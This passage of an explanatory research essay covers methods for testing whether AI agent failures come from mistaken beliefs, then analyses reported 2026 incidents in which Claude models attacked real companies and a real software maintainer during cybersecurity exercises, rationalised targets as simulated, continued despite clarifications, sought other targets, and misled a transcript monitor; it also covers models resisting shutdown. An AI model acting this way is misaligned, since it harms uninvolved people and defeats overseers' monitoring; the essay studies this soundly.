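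An edit also avoids most of the ways inserted text can affect the agent other than by changing its belief, since an edit has no wording, position or apparent author. But it requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers usually don't have for commercial models. Anthropic was able to use activation readings when it investigated harmful runs because the models were its own.

### How activation edits go wrong

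An edit can change more than the intended belief. The direction that encodes "the key is in the drawer" may overlap with the one for "the drawer is open", so the experimenter should also measure related beliefs before and after the edit. An edit can also push activations into a range that the network never produces by itself, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Restoring the activations' original length, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The experimenter can also apply a random edit of the same size to see how much any disturbance would change the outcome.

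This control was decisive for Okcu and colleagues. They could predict fairly well how firmly the model favoured one move from the activations at the end of its reasoning. But adding a direction associated with a particular move switched the model to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing a small part of the activations with the same part from another decision never produced the intended switch. Replacing all the activations in a window of up to 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer they tried.

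An experimenter can therefore read information from a model without being able to change the model's action by editing it. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model ignores this information. The reasoning for one move was typically about 1,480 tokens long, so an edit to the last 12 left most of the text supporting the original move unchanged. The model could have used that text to recover the original move, much as the later layers of Othello-GPT restored the original disc. The edits also targeted the choice of move, so they don't show whether changing the encoded position of the key or the door would have worked better.

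## Telling wrong beliefs from poor planning and long histories

Most experimenters can't edit a model's activations, but they can narrow down the cause of a failure by giving the agent several kinds of help, separately and together. If the kitchen agent succeeds once it is told where the key is, a wrong belief is a plausible cause. If it also needs to be told what to do next, planning is part of the problem. If shortening its history helps as much as telling it where the key is, the history may have been too long for the agent to keep track of the key's location.

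### Replacing one part of a system

Engineers used this method on other AI systems before language-model agents existed. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a program that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the photo, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without seeing the photo, and a reranker picks the best one. Crowdworkers corrected the output of one component at a time, and the rest of the program then ran on the corrected version. These are the results for 1,000 photos:

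| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The program's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

Correcting one part can also make the final result worse. For one photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. With the corrected list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) reports a similar case, in which a booking assistant completed 70.5% of conversations without any database results and 65.4% with the correct ones.

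In dialogue systems, the "belief state" is a record of what the user has asked for, such as a cheap hotel in the north. *MultiWOZ* (2018), which presents a collection of 10,438 conversations between tourists and a clerk, tested a system that received the correct belief state from human annotations. The system offered a suitable place in about 71% of cases, compared with 99% on an older and simpler collection. Mistakes about the user's wishes can't explain the remaining failures. But the test didn't include a run without the correct state, so it doesn't show how much that state helped.

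In recent memory tests, agents also failed some tasks even when they were given accurate information about the user. According to *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), 17 models scored between 81.6% and 96.5% on one benchmark when they received the user's true current state. On another, VitaBench 2.0, no model scored above 52.7% even with the user's true preferences in the prompt.

### Three oracles in six combinations

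In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha and colleagues applied this approach to agents. Since a language-model agent has no separate state tracker or planner to replace, three programs, which they call oracles, changed the agent's prompt at every step:

- The state oracle describes the current situation, for example by giving the agent's location on a grid.
- The planning oracle gives the next subtask, such as a cell to reach first. The agent can carry it out without thinking further ahead.
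- The history oracle deletes all the earlier steps and rewrites the task as if it began from the current state.

The history oracle can only be used with the state oracle, because an agent with neither its history nor a description of the state couldn't know what it had already done. That leaves three options: no help with the state, a state description, or a state description with a pruned history. Each is possible with or without the planning oracle, which makes six configurations.

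The oracles use only information that the agent already has, so the state oracle supplies the information state, not the full world state. In a search task, it lists what the agent has found so far but doesn't reveal where the target is, so any improvement can't come from letting the agent skip the search. Rakhsha and colleagues also gave the help from the start of new runs, which avoids the regression to the mean that comes with restarting failed ones.

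### The three worlds

A program generates the tasks and can calculate the best actions at any step.

| World | Task | Main difficulty | Size of tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | Remove surplus numbers from a list, working from left to right | Each removal shifts the positions of later numbers | 2 to 20 removals | 3,000 |
| TreeWorld | Find a value in a branching tree by asking for the children of one node at a time | Remembering which branches are still unexplored | 5 to 60 nodes | 2,400 |
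| GridWorld | Walk to a goal and avoid holes | Finding a short route | 1 to 60 moves | 1,300 |

Suppose a ListWorld agent has to turn the list 7, 4, 9, 2 into 4, 2, with positions counted from zero. It first removes the 7 at position 0, which moves the 9 from position 2 to position 1. If the agent still believes the 9 is at position 2, it will remove the 2 instead, and it can't put the 2 back.

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Rakhsha and colleagues also tested three Gemma 3 models and GPT-4o in ListWorld. The Qwen3 models ran in "non-thinking" mode, which turns off their long reasoning, but they still wrote some reasoning before each action. In preliminary runs, thinking mode did worse because the models reached their token limits.

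### Different obstacles in different worlds

These are the success rates of the 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over all task lengths:

| Help | ListWorld | TreeWorld | GridWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 49% | 73% |
| Next subtask | 19% | 65% | 96% |
| State | 30% | 93% | 88% |
| State and next subtask | 33% | 97% | 98% |
| State and pruned history | 53% | 66% | 76% |
| All three | 64% | 82% | 81% |

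In TreeWorld, the state description alone removed most of the failures, so this model's main obstacle was keeping track of what it had found. In GridWorld, giving the model the next subtask helped more than the state description did. In ListWorld, neither helped much until the history was removed, and more than a third of runs still failed with all three kinds of help.

The next table averages the changes in success, in percentage points, over all four Qwen3 models and over the settings of the other oracles:

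| World | State | Next subtask | Pruned history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | +10 | +5 | +25 |
| TreeWorld | +18 | +14 | +4 |
| GridWorld | +9 | +19 | −11 |

In their own comparison, on tasks of matched difficulty, Rakhsha and colleagues also find that the state oracle helps most in TreeWorld, probably because the agent has to go back to branches it left earlier. They describe its effect in GridWorld as small. The effect there averages 9 points but varies widely between models. Without the other oracles, the state description raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success by 29 points and lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's by 15.

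Planning is also hard to separate from belief in GridWorld, because a hint to go to a particular cell next tells the agent roughly where it is. This may be why the state description added 15 points for the largest model without the hint and only 2 with it. The TreeWorld hints are vaguer, such as advice to ask about a node the agent hasn't asked about yet, and the state description still added 32 points there even with the hint.

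The oracles also required changes to the example runs in each prompt. These had to contain oracle text in the same format as the real run, or the models did worse. If an experimenter adds a true-state note but the agent's examples contain no such notes, performance might recover little because the format is unfamiliar. But if the examples change too, the two configurations differ by more than the oracle's information. None of the six configurations contains neutral text, so *LUMINA* can't measure how much extra text alone would have helped.

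### Matching difficulty across model sizes

A model that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any help. To compare model sizes fairly, Rakhsha and colleagues chose longer tasks for larger models. In ListWorld and TreeWorld, they picked lengths at which each model succeeded about 30% of the time. The larger models never did that badly in GridWorld, so the target there was about 75%.

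On these matched tasks, larger models tended to gain more from the state description. Pruning the history helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and harmed the two larger ones, while the benefit of the planning oracle didn't depend much on size. The contrast was similar in TreeWorld over all task lengths. The state description raised the smallest model's success only from 24% to 29%, and pruning then raised it to 54%. The largest model's success rose from 49% to 93% with the state description, then fell to 66% with pruning.

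However, matching the success rates meant giving the larger models longer tasks. Longer tasks have more to keep track of, which could explain why these models gained more from the state description. Task length is less likely to explain the harm from pruning, because pruning should be more useful when the history is longer.

Pruning doesn't always harm larger models, either. In ListWorld it helped every Qwen3 model, and it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success from 19% to 62% when the agent already had the state description. The harm came from the other two worlds. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that in GridWorld it helps an agent to know where it has come from, even though an agent with a complete description of the state doesn't, in principle, need its history. An agent that can't see its previous moves might, for instance, walk back and forth between two cells.

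### A long history or a history of mistakes

Pruning an agent's history removes old mistakes as well as old text, so a gain from pruning could come from removing either one. Wang and colleagues cut the history of household agents to two turns and found that the agents still ignored an observation. That check also couldn't separate the two effects.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of a long history from poor planning with a simple adding task. The model has a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It doesn't need to plan or know anything else. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step, but the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

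Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so a wrong total inherited from the edited history didn't count against it. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct history, but errors still lowered their accuracy.

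The experimenter can make the same comparison with an agent by testing it once with a full-length history in which only the mistakes are corrected, and once with a pruned history. The corrected history has to match the world, because Pakhomov and colleagues' agents did worse when the history showed a correct action that had never happened.

### Small errors in long tasks

In *LUMINA*, more than 60% of the agents' steps were among the best available even on tasks where almost no run succeeded. Rakhsha and colleagues call this share step accuracy. It can be much higher than the success rate because a long task gives the agent many chances to make a mistake.

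Suppose each step is correct with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing $t$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^t$$

With $p = 0.95$ and 20 steps, this is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. With $p = 0.99$, it is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Improving four steps in every hundred therefore raises success by 46 points. The effect of the same improvement depends on the length of the task:

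| Steps | Success at 95% step accuracy | Success at 99% step accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 points |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 46 points |
| 60 | 5% | 55% | 50 points |
| 200 | 0% | 13% | 13 points |

Success can recover by 46 points even if false beliefs caused a wrong action at only one step in 25, because those few errors were enough to ruin the runs. An experimenter who sees only the recovery might therefore overestimate how badly the agent had lost track of the world. Any other small improvement, such as fewer mistyped commands, could have an equally large effect. Reporting step accuracy as well as success lets readers see that a small change in the first produced a large change in the second.

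The formula is only a guide. Sinha and colleagues point out that it assumes that accuracy stays constant and the agent never corrects itself. Their own models became less accurate as the task went on. ListWorld nearly meets the second assumption because a wrong removal can't be undone. In GridWorld, an agent that takes a wrong turn can walk back if it has enough moves left.

### Help that works only in combination

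Suppose the kitchen agent believes the key is on the table and also keeps returning to the front door before it has the key. One note gives the key's location. Another gives a plan, "Fetch the key before you try the door." These success rates are invented:

| | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Without the location | 10% | 10% |
| With the location | 10% | 70% |

Neither kind of help works alone, as was true for the agent that had a false belief and no command for opening drawers. The two notes together raise success by 60 points.

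How much of the 60-point gain is attributed to the belief depends on the arbitrary order in which the experimenter adds the location and the plan, because the gain requires both. The location contributes nothing if it is added first and all 60 points if it is added after the plan.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, settles this by averaging over every possible order. Here it assigns 30 points to each note. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses it to divide credit among an agent's modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent, such as tools, memory and instructions to plan. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions that require several facts, self-reflection had a Shapley value close to zero, but its effect depended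 on the other additions. In ten repetitions, adding self-reflection to an agent with tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193. When the agent also had instructions for structured reasoning, its score stayed about the same (0.215 without self-reflection and 0.220 with it).

GPT-4o's results in ListWorld contain an even stronger interaction:

| | No subtask | Next subtask |
|---|---|---|
| **No state** | 68% | 28% |
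| **State** | 79% | 83% |

The state description raises the success rate by 11 points if it is added first and by 55 if it is added after the subtask. The subtask raises the success rate by 4 points if the agent already has the state description and lowers it by 40 if not. The Shapley values average these effects, giving +33 for the state description and −18 for the subtask. The subtask's value is negative even though it slightly helps an agent that knows the state, so the four success rates are more informative than either average.

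Rakhsha and colleagues don't explain why the subtask alone hurt performance so much. It may have misled a model that was wrong about the current list. They take pruning's effect on GPT-4o as further evidence that pruning can hurt larger models, but it lowered GPT-4o's success only without the subtask, from 79% to 62%. With the subtask, pruning raised success from 83% to 97%, the highest of the six results.

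Giving a model only part of one kind of help can also lower its accuracy. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B received evidence in stages. On one type of task, its accuracy was 55.4% with no added evidence, 36.9% with part of the evidence and 70.0% with all of it.

### What the results don't show about current models

The models in *LUMINA* are much weaker than current frontier models, and the four Qwen3 models ran without their long reasoning, which can change the results. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were no longer affected by errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. When the model had to do all the additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few steps without written reasoning, while GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176. Whether pruning helps or harms a non-thinking model therefore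 doesn't predict its effect on a model that reasons at length before acting.

The trend towards larger gains from the state description can't be extended to frontier models either, because it comes from four sizes of one model family on three artificial games, and the larger models were tested on longer tasks. Help of any kind may also matter less as models improve. In Liu's experiments, the best combination of additions beat the full set by 32% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 19% for the 70-billion-parameter one, and less than 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

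The main obstacle may be different for newer models. Deb and Krishnan attribute most failures in their ordering task to poor decisions after a correct diagnosis, but this evidence comes from a single task. To locate the obstacle for a current model, an experimenter would have to rerun the combinations on tasks long enough that the model sometimes fails.

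## Testing whether harmful actions came from a mistaken belief

Experimenters can run the same kind of test on an agent that has done something harmful. If the agent's reasoning shows that it mistook a real target for a simulated one, they correct that belief, let the agent continue, and measure how often it stops instead of how often it succeeds.

### The incidents and the first explanation

In 2026, several Claude models from the AI company Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real organisations and people during cybersecurity exercises. In Anthropic's tests, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, internet access was deliberate.

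In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that view in September, after further tests. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It describes the behaviour as a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, had been more cautious because AISI could not yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

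Both organisations then restarted runs from chosen points, edited what the model read and measured what it did next. They did not reconnect the models to the real targets. In the longer replays, another language model made up the tools' replies. This creates a problem that ordinary belief interventions don't have, because the statement "this target is real" was true in the original run but is false in the replay. A model that dismisses it is right about its current environment. For this reason, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's follow-up study, leaves OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results. In 89% of runs in a related test, that model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

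### Cues that the target was real

The most serious of Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed this run from action 58, when the model was only exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to a harmful plan. In some replays the researchers edited the latest tool output to look more like the real internet, for example by adding genuine-looking security certificates, and in others they made it look more like a simulation. The model then continued for five turns.

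At action 67, the realism cues raised how often the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. The model acted outside the exercise in near 45% of replays with either kind of cue or with none. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays, again with no clear effect from the cues. In one replay, the model noted that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

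A model that writes "this might be real" does not necessarily believe it, so this result may not be the corrected belief with no recovery that it appears to be in the four-outcome table. When the researchers asked the model at the end of these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, 17% of answers acknowledged this after the realism cues, 10% without them, and 3% after the simulation cues. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap. The cues changed what the model mentioned much more than what it concluded when asked.

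Even a model whose belief guides its actions could behave like this. Suppose it carries on whenever the expected harm is smaller than the value it places on finishing the task:

$$p \cdot H < G$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the target being real, $H$ is the harm if the target is real, and $G$ is the value of finishing. If the model rates the harm at four times the value of finishing, it will continue as long as $p$ is below 25%. A cue that raised $p$ from 2% to 20% would add doubts to its reasoning without changing its actions. Such a model would be reckless, but its actions would still depend on its belief, and a correction that raised $p$ above 25% should stop it.

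Anthropic tried a belief intervention by adding a line to the tool output saying that the server was live on the public internet and not an emulation or replica. The rate at which the model followed its original course fell to 0%, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

A model that didn't care whether its target was real would have had little reason to look for a simulated one, so this is good evidence that the belief affected its behaviour. The line may also have worked as a warning, because ruling out the explanation the model kept giving could suggest that someone was watching. Anthropic doesn't report testing a neutral line in the same position, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the fact itself.

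### Starting the model's reasoning for it

A second incident seemed to fit the original explanation much better. It involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers similar to Mythos 5 in ability. The model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack.

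Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, with each replay lasting up to ten actions. In some replays the researchers edited the context, and in others they wrote the first words of the model's reasoning and let the model continue.

| Edit | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's identifying details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
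| Reasoning begins with a statement that the situation is real | 100% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The original decision to stop was therefore mostly luck. Seeing a real company's name was rarely enough to make the model stop, but it always stopped once it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. It seems to have had trouble inferring this from the evidence, rather than choosing the right action once it believed it.

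The neutral statement is the proper control for the statement that the situation is real, so the effect is 86 percentage points, not 94.5. Even this may overstate the effect of the belief itself. Okcu and colleagues could change most of their agent's moves by adding a sentence to its reasoning, and a model that appears to have just written that it is attacking a real company would naturally go on to consider stopping.

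The researchers also replayed the period when the model tested whether the internet was real. Without intervention, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never engaged the targets, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

In another replay, they told the model it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. The model quit every time within four turns of losing its original target, and 40% of the time within ten turns of the point where it was debating whether the internet was real. The offer contained no information about the internet, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation for the model's actions.

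### A mistaken belief about permission

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real company's website. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. The company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's, and the model assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged access.

Anthropic tested both beliefs:

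| Added text | Only viewed pages or data | Took more intrusive action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Giving the model more evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected, since it already correctly believed this. An experimenter who had tested only that belief might have concluded that the model's beliefs didn't affect its actions.

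The results for the banner and the operator's note suggest that the model acted on a false belief about permission. However, both texts forbid the action as well as describing the situation, so the model may have obeyed them without changing its belief. The false belief was also careless. The model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, but when the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

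### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person

AISI's incident also involved Mythos 5, which targeted the maintainer of a public software project, a real person with no connection to the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described such people as simulated "personas".

Järviniemi and colleagues tested that belief by editing the summary that replaces the history in a long run. They took a summary made just before a harmful step, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They restarted the run from the edited summary 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, with up to 50 turns per replay. They also asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

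Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparation for the next step as continuing. With so few replays, the true rate of continuing could be as low as 86%.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. The model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. They find it worrying that the number was not zero, but it is just as informative that the prohibition stopped the attack in most replays, which the 16 clarifications about the maintainer had not done.

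Taken at face value, this means that Mythos 5 knew it would harm a real person and went ahead. There are two reasons to doubt this reading. First, the edited summary still contained the plan and the work done so far, so it gave the model conflicting signals. Second, when Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the question after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications, the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. A belief check at the start would have shown that the correction had succeeded, even though it had partly worn off by the time the model acted.

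The result also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. When the models were instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

These replays can't show how common such behaviour is, because they all start from one especially bad run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a companion to AISI's study, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. To test this behaviour more broadly, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its exercise. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus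 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

The low rates for the newer Claude models may depend on their suspicion that they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. The newer models suspected this far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have become better behaved or better at recognising a test. A model that stops after a correction may also be reacting to a belief that it is being tested, so an experimenter needs to check for that belief.

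### Reminders that fade

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued acting harmfully largely because it was already doing so. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message shortly before harmful actions, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it read. It stopped in 55% with one turn between the message and the action, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. It never stopped without a message. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

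Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and thinks it may also have biased how the model read new evidence. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of momentum from that of the reminder's distance, because the model kept acting during the turns that pushed the reminder further back. Putting the same amount of unrelated text after the reminder would show whether the model's activity matters or only the reminder's position. The effect of Zhao and colleagues' guidance also faded in ordinary customer-service tasks, though much more slowly.

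### The same evidence in and out of context

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet when it saw them in isolation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the run, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real 27% of the time.

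The two figures come from different situations, because the fresh copies had to answer a question about each output and the original model did not. But that difference explains only the 27% of outputs on which the original model took no position. On most outputs, it took the opposite position from the fresh copies.

There is also a legitimate reason for context to matter. The prompt had told the original model that it had no internet access, so it had good grounds to begin with a strong expectation of a simulation. The fresh copies lacked that information. The belief-update rule shows how long such an expectation should survive. Suppose the model gives the internet a 1% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each new output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a replica. After seven independent outputs the odds are

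$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^7 = \frac{128}{99}$$

and a real internet is the more likely explanation. The outputs were not fully independent, since a good enough replica would produce all of them. Still, this run had more than 1,800 actions, and a reasonable observer should at least have become less sure of the simulation.

Mythos 5 became more sure that its actions would not affect real systems as it moved towards carrying out its harmful plan. Anthropic paused the original run at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model carried out the plan. It then rose to about 40% after the program had summarised the history for the second time, and nothing in the outside world explains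 these changes.

The internal research model showed a weaker form of the same bias. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of a real internet, whereas the model had judged 31% that way in its reasoning at the time. When the researchers accused it of bias, it always conceded at least part of the charge, and in 28% of answers it changed its conclusion to say that the internet was real.

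### Stated belief as rationalisation

A false belief can cause a harmful action, but a model can also produce the belief to justify an action it is already inclined to take. Anthropic designed several of its questions to distinguish these cases. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

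Contradictory answers like these can't all be honest reports of a settled belief, but the model might have no settled belief and work out a new answer each time. Anthropic found that rephrasing a question changed the answers, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it treated the year being 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, and every invalid reason supported the conclusion that let it continue.

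Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning" in favour of completing the task. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so sound arguments for that conclusion were easy to find, and the model had to use bad arguments only to reach the false one. A model that strongly expected to be in a simulation, for reasons unrelated to completing the task, would also err towards concluding that it was in one. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have taught its models to expect one whenever they are unsure.

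Anthropic also used two tools to interpret the model's activations. The first measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, it found activations associated with words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The second tool turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the description indicated that something was real, although the text expressed no doubt. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%), the descriptions repeatedly indicated that the model was rationalising.

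Anthropic calls these readings inconclusive on their own. The descriptions can contain invented content, and the first tool gives scores only for single words. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may also be an accurate summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. For the research model, the rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers where it said it would not attack a real target but carried on. The signal did not reliably appear in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Because the signal appeared in only 5% of the first group, the second group would need about 60 answers before its absence there meant much.

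Whether or not Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, its stated belief misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. The system, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, but about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed.

### When clarification removed the behaviour

A 2025 case turned out differently. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that some models solving mathematics problems interfered with a script that was about to shut down their computer, even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

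Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it treated finishing the problems as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. They then added an explicit instruction that allowing the shutdown was more important than completing the remaining problems. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini when given the same instruction.

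This supports the view that the models had misunderstood what the user wanted. The clarification concerned the user's priorities, not a fact about the world, so the result does not directly contradict the Mythos 5 results. The clarification resembles the prohibitions in the 2026 replays, which also worked in most cases, and both are ambiguous because a clearer instruction may correct a misunderstanding or may be harder to disregard. The models also read the clarification at the beginning, before they had a course of action to defend, whereas Mythos 5 received its corrections in the middle of a plan.

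### Which explanation fits

An honest mistake about permission explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well, though the model hardly checked. An honest mistake explains the research model's behaviour less well. That model investigated, and it stopped when its reasoning included the truth, but it leaned towards the answer that let it continue. Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the model could recognise the same evidence out of context and lost its doubt as the evidence grew.

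A belief can be a rationalisation and still affect what a model does. A model may adopt a belief because its plan requires it, then depend on that belief to continue. Such a model would explain away ambiguous cues, abandon its original course when a plain statement ruled out the belief, and then look for another target it could regard as simulated. Mythos 5 did all three in Anthropic's replays. This account fits the replays better than the idea that the model was simply deceived or that it didn't care.

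A mistaken belief explains AISI's replays less well, since Mythos 5 continued even after reading plain statements that the maintainer was real. It may have disbelieved them, as the rest of the summary gave it some reason to. It may have accepted them and then lost track of them as it worked, which would fit both its changing answers and the fading effect of the reminders. Or it may have believed them and attacked anyway, which is the most alarming possibility but also the one that depends most on taking the model's answers literally. The replays don't settle which of these happened.

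Much of the uncertainty comes from corrections that combined a fact with a prohibition, or that changed only one of two relevant beliefs. An experimenter could vary the two separately with four notes:

| | Permission | No permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Real target** | "This server belongs to a real company, which has agreed to the test." | "This server belongs to a real company, which has not agreed to the test." |
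| **Simulated target** | "This server is simulated and is part of the exercise." | "This server is simulated and is not part of the exercise." |

If the model stops only in the top right cell, it is responding to possible harm to someone who has not agreed. If it stops in both cells on the right, it is responding to the lack of permission alone. If it continues in all four cells, either it has not taken in the notes or neither belief is enough to stop it. A belief check just before the action could reveal whether it has taken them in. Inserting each note immediately before the harmful step in some runs and three turns earlier in others would also measure how much of the correction's effect remains after the model continues with its task.
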